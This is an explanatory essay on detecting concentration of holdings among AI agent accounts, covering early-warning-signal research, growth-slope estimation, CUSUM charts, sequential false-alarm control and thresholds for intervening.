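Ecologists have looked for signals that appear before a system begins to change rapidly. Marten Scheffer and others argued in 2009 that many systems recover more slowly from small shocks as they approach a tipping point. The effects of each shock then last longer, so the system's state resembles its previous state more closely (higher autocorrelation) and the effects of successive shocks add up (higher variance). An observer could in principle detect both changes without knowing how the system works.

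For agent accounts, both signals depend on the growth slope. If b is between −1 and 0, balances tend to return to a common level after a shock. The autocorrelation of each account's log balance is 1 + b, and the variance of log balances settles at

variance of noise ÷ (1 − (1 + b)²)

With monthly noise of 0.3, the variance is 0.12 when b is −0.5 and 0.47 when b is −0.1. Both signals therefore rise as b approaches zero. But a monitor that can follow individual accounts can estimate b directly and has little need for these signals. They might help an observer who sees only one series, such as the top share, although a more volatile token price would also raise the variance.

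Early warning signals such as rising variance have a poor record as predictors. In *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions*, Boettiger and Hastings (2012) fitted two models to each of three data series, one model of a stable system and one of a system approaching a tipping point. They simulated 500 new series from each model and checked how well rising variance distinguished the two groups.

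| Series | Tipping points caught with 5% false alarms | False alarms when catching 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated population | 25% | 49% |
| Water fleas in a laboratory | 5.0% | 81% |
| Ice-core record of a glaciation | 5.4% | 93% |

In the second and third rows, rising variance was hardly better than raising alarms at random. Comparing how well the two models fitted each series did much better at the same 5% false-alarm rate, catching 61%, 34% and 100%. The conditions were favourable because the simulated systems had exactly the kind of tipping point the theory assumes.

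Historical examples can make the signals look better than they are. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, simulated a population that could collapse by chance in a constant environment. Variance and autocorrelation rose before the collapse more often in the 266 collapsed runs they examined than in otherwise identical ones. This happens because a population that reaches the threshold by chance gets there through a quick series of steps in the same direction, which looks like slow recovery.

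The same mistake is easy to make with agents, so analysts have to test a warning threshold both on platforms where one account came to dominate and on platforms where none did. An analyst who looked only at ten platforms of the first kind might find that the dominant account's share had climbed for months on all ten. But an account's share may have climbed just as steadily on many platforms where no account went on to dominate.

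*Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues, 2026) compared warning signals in ten beehives in northern Italy. Five had mite infestations and collapsed, and five survived. Each signal's score was the chance that it was stronger in a collapsing hive than in a surviving one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Variance scored 0.32 with daily temperatures and 0.53 with readings every 20 minutes, and autocorrelation scored 0.48 and 0.38. A decline in average temperature did better, at 0.57 and 0.66, though ten hives are too few for precise estimates. In simulated colonies, the signals took about four years of data to become statistically significant.

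In *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis*, Jäger and Füllsack (2019) found that whole classes of systems show the usual warning signals, rising variance and autocorrelation, without any tipping point. Boerlijst, Oudman and de Roos (2013) show in *Catastrophic Collapse Can Occur without Early Warning* that fairly simple ecological models can collapse with no rise in these signals. A monitor of agent accounts should therefore not raise an alarm because of a rise in variance or autocorrelation alone, or treat the absence of a rise as reassuring.

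### A monitoring procedure

The growth slope should therefore come first, with the other statistics as checks. A monitor could proceed as follows:

1. **Fix the definition of a holder.** The monitor should choose a main definition before seeing the results, repeat the calculations under a few reasonable alternatives, and publish the range. The change in a statistic can be much less sensitive to this choice than its level. Merging accounts 2 and 3 adds 390 points to the HHI at date 1 but alters its rise by date 2 by only four.
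2. **Remove deposits and internal transfers.** On x402, Ling and colleagues found that the largest swings in the number of payments came overwhelmingly from operators starting and stopping their own campaigns. An unfiltered monitor would mostly detect the dates of those campaigns.
3. **Estimate the slope every month.** Each estimate should cover all accounts open at the start of that month, with closures counted as losses. Averaging the latest twelve estimates gives a steadier figure, but successive averages share eleven months of data. Three high averages in a row may therefore reflect one unusual month.
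4. **Compare shares with a no-advantage baseline.** Shuffling the growth rates among accounts gives this baseline. If the top share and HHI rise as much as they really did in more than 5% of the shuffles, the rise is weak evidence of an advantage to size.
5. **Check the tail later.** Once or twice a year is enough, using the same threshold rule each time. If alpha has not moved, this does not cancel a clear result from the slope.

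The monitor should keep the dates and results of all its checks, including those that found nothing. Otherwise nobody can tell how many chances it had to find something by luck.

### Looking every month

A test at the 5% level gives a false alarm in one month out of 20 when growth is proportional. With twelve independent monthly tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95¹² = 46%

The arithmetic differs if each test uses all the data collected so far, because the tests then share data. The statistician Klim McPherson showed in 1974 that ten such tests raise a 5% error rate to nearly 20%, according to the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*. Running each of the ten tests at the 1.07% level brings the overall rate back to 5%.

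For twelve independent tests, the corresponding level is 0.43%. This controls false alarms for one year, but monitoring will presumably continue after that. A spending rule handles monitoring with no end date by dividing a fixed total error rate among all future tests. *Continuous Monitoring via Repeated Significance* (2024) explores rules based on a geometric series. For example, a rule could allot 0.5% to the first month and 90% of the previous month's amount to each later month, so the total never exceeds 5%. But the level falls to 0.16% by the twelfth month, and a change that begins after several years would have to be very large for the test to detect it.

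*E-detectors* (2022) explains that if a method limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, its typical delay in detecting a change grows with the time before the change begins. The alternative is to accept that false alarms will happen eventually, and limit how often they do.

A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, does this by adding up small deviations that would be unremarkable individually. Let z be the month's slope estimate divided by its standard error. In the version that Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, describes for detecting increases, the running total is

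new total = the larger of 0 and (old total + z − k)

The allowance k is half the shift that the monitor is meant to detect, measured in standard errors. It pulls the total back towards zero when nothing has changed. The alarm sounds when the total exceeds a limit, h.

With 18 accounts, balances spread as widely as in the ten-account example, and monthly noise of 0.3, the standard error of each month's slope is about 0.10. A true slope of 0.10 is therefore a shift of one standard error, and k is 0.5. In this example, h is 5 and the slope becomes positive in month 3.

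| Month | Estimated slope | z | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.04 | −0.4 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.07 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.13 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| 5 | 0.16 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 6 | 0.09 | 0.9 | 2.2 |
| 7 | 0.15 | 1.5 | 3.2 |
| 8 | 0.06 | 0.6 | 3.3 |
| 9 | 0.14 | 1.4 | 4.2 |
| 10 | 0.16 | 1.6 | 5.3 |

The alarm sounds in month 10, although none of the ten estimates would have been significant at the 5% level by itself, even in a one-sided test for an increase. Separate monthly tests at the 0.43% level would detect a slope of 0.10 in only about 5% of months.

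With k = 0.5 and h = 5, a chart that watches for both increases and decreases gives a false alarm every 465 periods on average, according to *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*. A chart that watches only for increases gives about half as many, which is less than one every 70 years if it is checked monthly. But running one on each of 1,000 platforms would still produce about one false alarm a month.

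These figures assume that the monthly estimates are independent and follow a bell curve around a known average. That average may not be zero, because temporary balances and closures can bias the slope, so a monitor should subtract the platform's normal slope, estimated from an earlier quiet period, before calculating z. The procedure's twelve-month averages should not be used in the chart because they overlap.

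*Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) gives a method that doesn't require a bell curve. It is like placing a new $1 bet every month that growth has stopped being proportional, at odds that give no expected profit if growth is still proportional. After m months without a change, the bets are worth at most m dollars on average. The chance that their total has reached the alarm threshold A by then is at most m ÷ A. With A = 240, the chance of a false alarm within twelve months is at most 5%. The monitor still has to describe proportional growth correctly to set fair odds.

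### How many alarms would be right

How far to trust an alarm depends on how common real concentration is. Suppose a monitor watches 1,000 platforms for a year, and larger holders have an advantage on 50 of them. The monitor detects 80% of these cases and raises false alarms on 5% of the other platforms. It then checks each alarm against new data, with the same error rates.

| | Real cases flagged | False alarms | Flagged platforms that are real cases |
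|---|---|---|---|
| After the first alarm | 40 of 50 | about 48 of 950 | 46% |
| After confirmation with new data | 32 of 50 | about 2 of 950 | 93% |

More than half of the first alarms are false, even though the test has a false-alarm rate of 5%. If only ten of the 1,000 platforms were real cases, 14% of first alarms would be right. Nobody yet knows what proportion of agent platforms are real cases, so a monitor should publish its results for several assumed values.

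Confirmation removes almost all the false alarms but raises missed cases from 10 to 18. Confirmation works this well only if the errors are independent. New data will not help if the same mistake recurs, such as missing a hidden link between accounts or failing to record a monthly deposit.

Changing the alarm threshold involves a similar trade-off. In *Including trait-based early warning signals helps predict population collapse*, a threshold of one standard deviation gave warnings up to 16 days before a tipping point, but more than half were false positives. With two standard deviations, the false-positive rate fell to about 10%, and the signals detected up to 65% of true cases. At those rates, a monitor of the 1,000 platforms would flag about 33 real cases and 95 false ones, so about a quarter of its alarms would be correct.

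In *Quantifying Limits*, Boettiger and Hastings object to the usual 5% convention because it treats a false alarm as worse than a missed catastrophe. The better choice depends on what happens after an alarm. A response is worthwhile if

probability that the alarm is right > cost of responding ÷ loss that responding would prevent

Suppose unchecked concentration would cost $1 million, and either a review of the accounts or a limit on deposits would prevent it. A $20,000 review is worthwhile if the alarm has more than a 2% chance of being right. A limit that costs honest users $600,000 is worthwhile only if that chance exceeds 60%. A first alarm has a 46% chance of being right, so it justifies the review but not the limit. A confirmed alarm justifies either.

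### When to inspect and when to intervene

Closer inspection would be justified by a CUSUM alarm, a slope that has risen from clearly negative to around zero and stayed there for several months, or a top share that has grown more than it did in 95% of the shuffles. Investigators should start by checking who controls the largest holders, where their money came from, and whether token prices explain their growth. They should also recalculate the slope without the largest account. If the slope then disappears, the finding concerns one successful account, which may still matter but is not evidence of a general advantage to size.

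Stronger action requires a positive slope in data collected after the alarm. The slope must be positive under every reasonable definition of a holder, with deposits and price changes removed. Top shares should also be rising faster than the baseline. The monitor could then warn the platform's users or a regulator, and ask the platform for ownership records it doesn't normally share. Limiting large accounts requires evidence that size itself causes faster growth, ideally from randomly assigned grants. Without that evidence, the limits might only penalise the most capable agents.

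If the slope is positive only when deposits are included, the monitor should first ask the owners why they are adding money to those accounts.

Some cases justify an alarm before statistical confirmation. If one operator already controls most of a platform's money, or could soon block other agents from compute they need, the risk exists whether or not its share is still growing, and waiting a year to find out would only delay the response.
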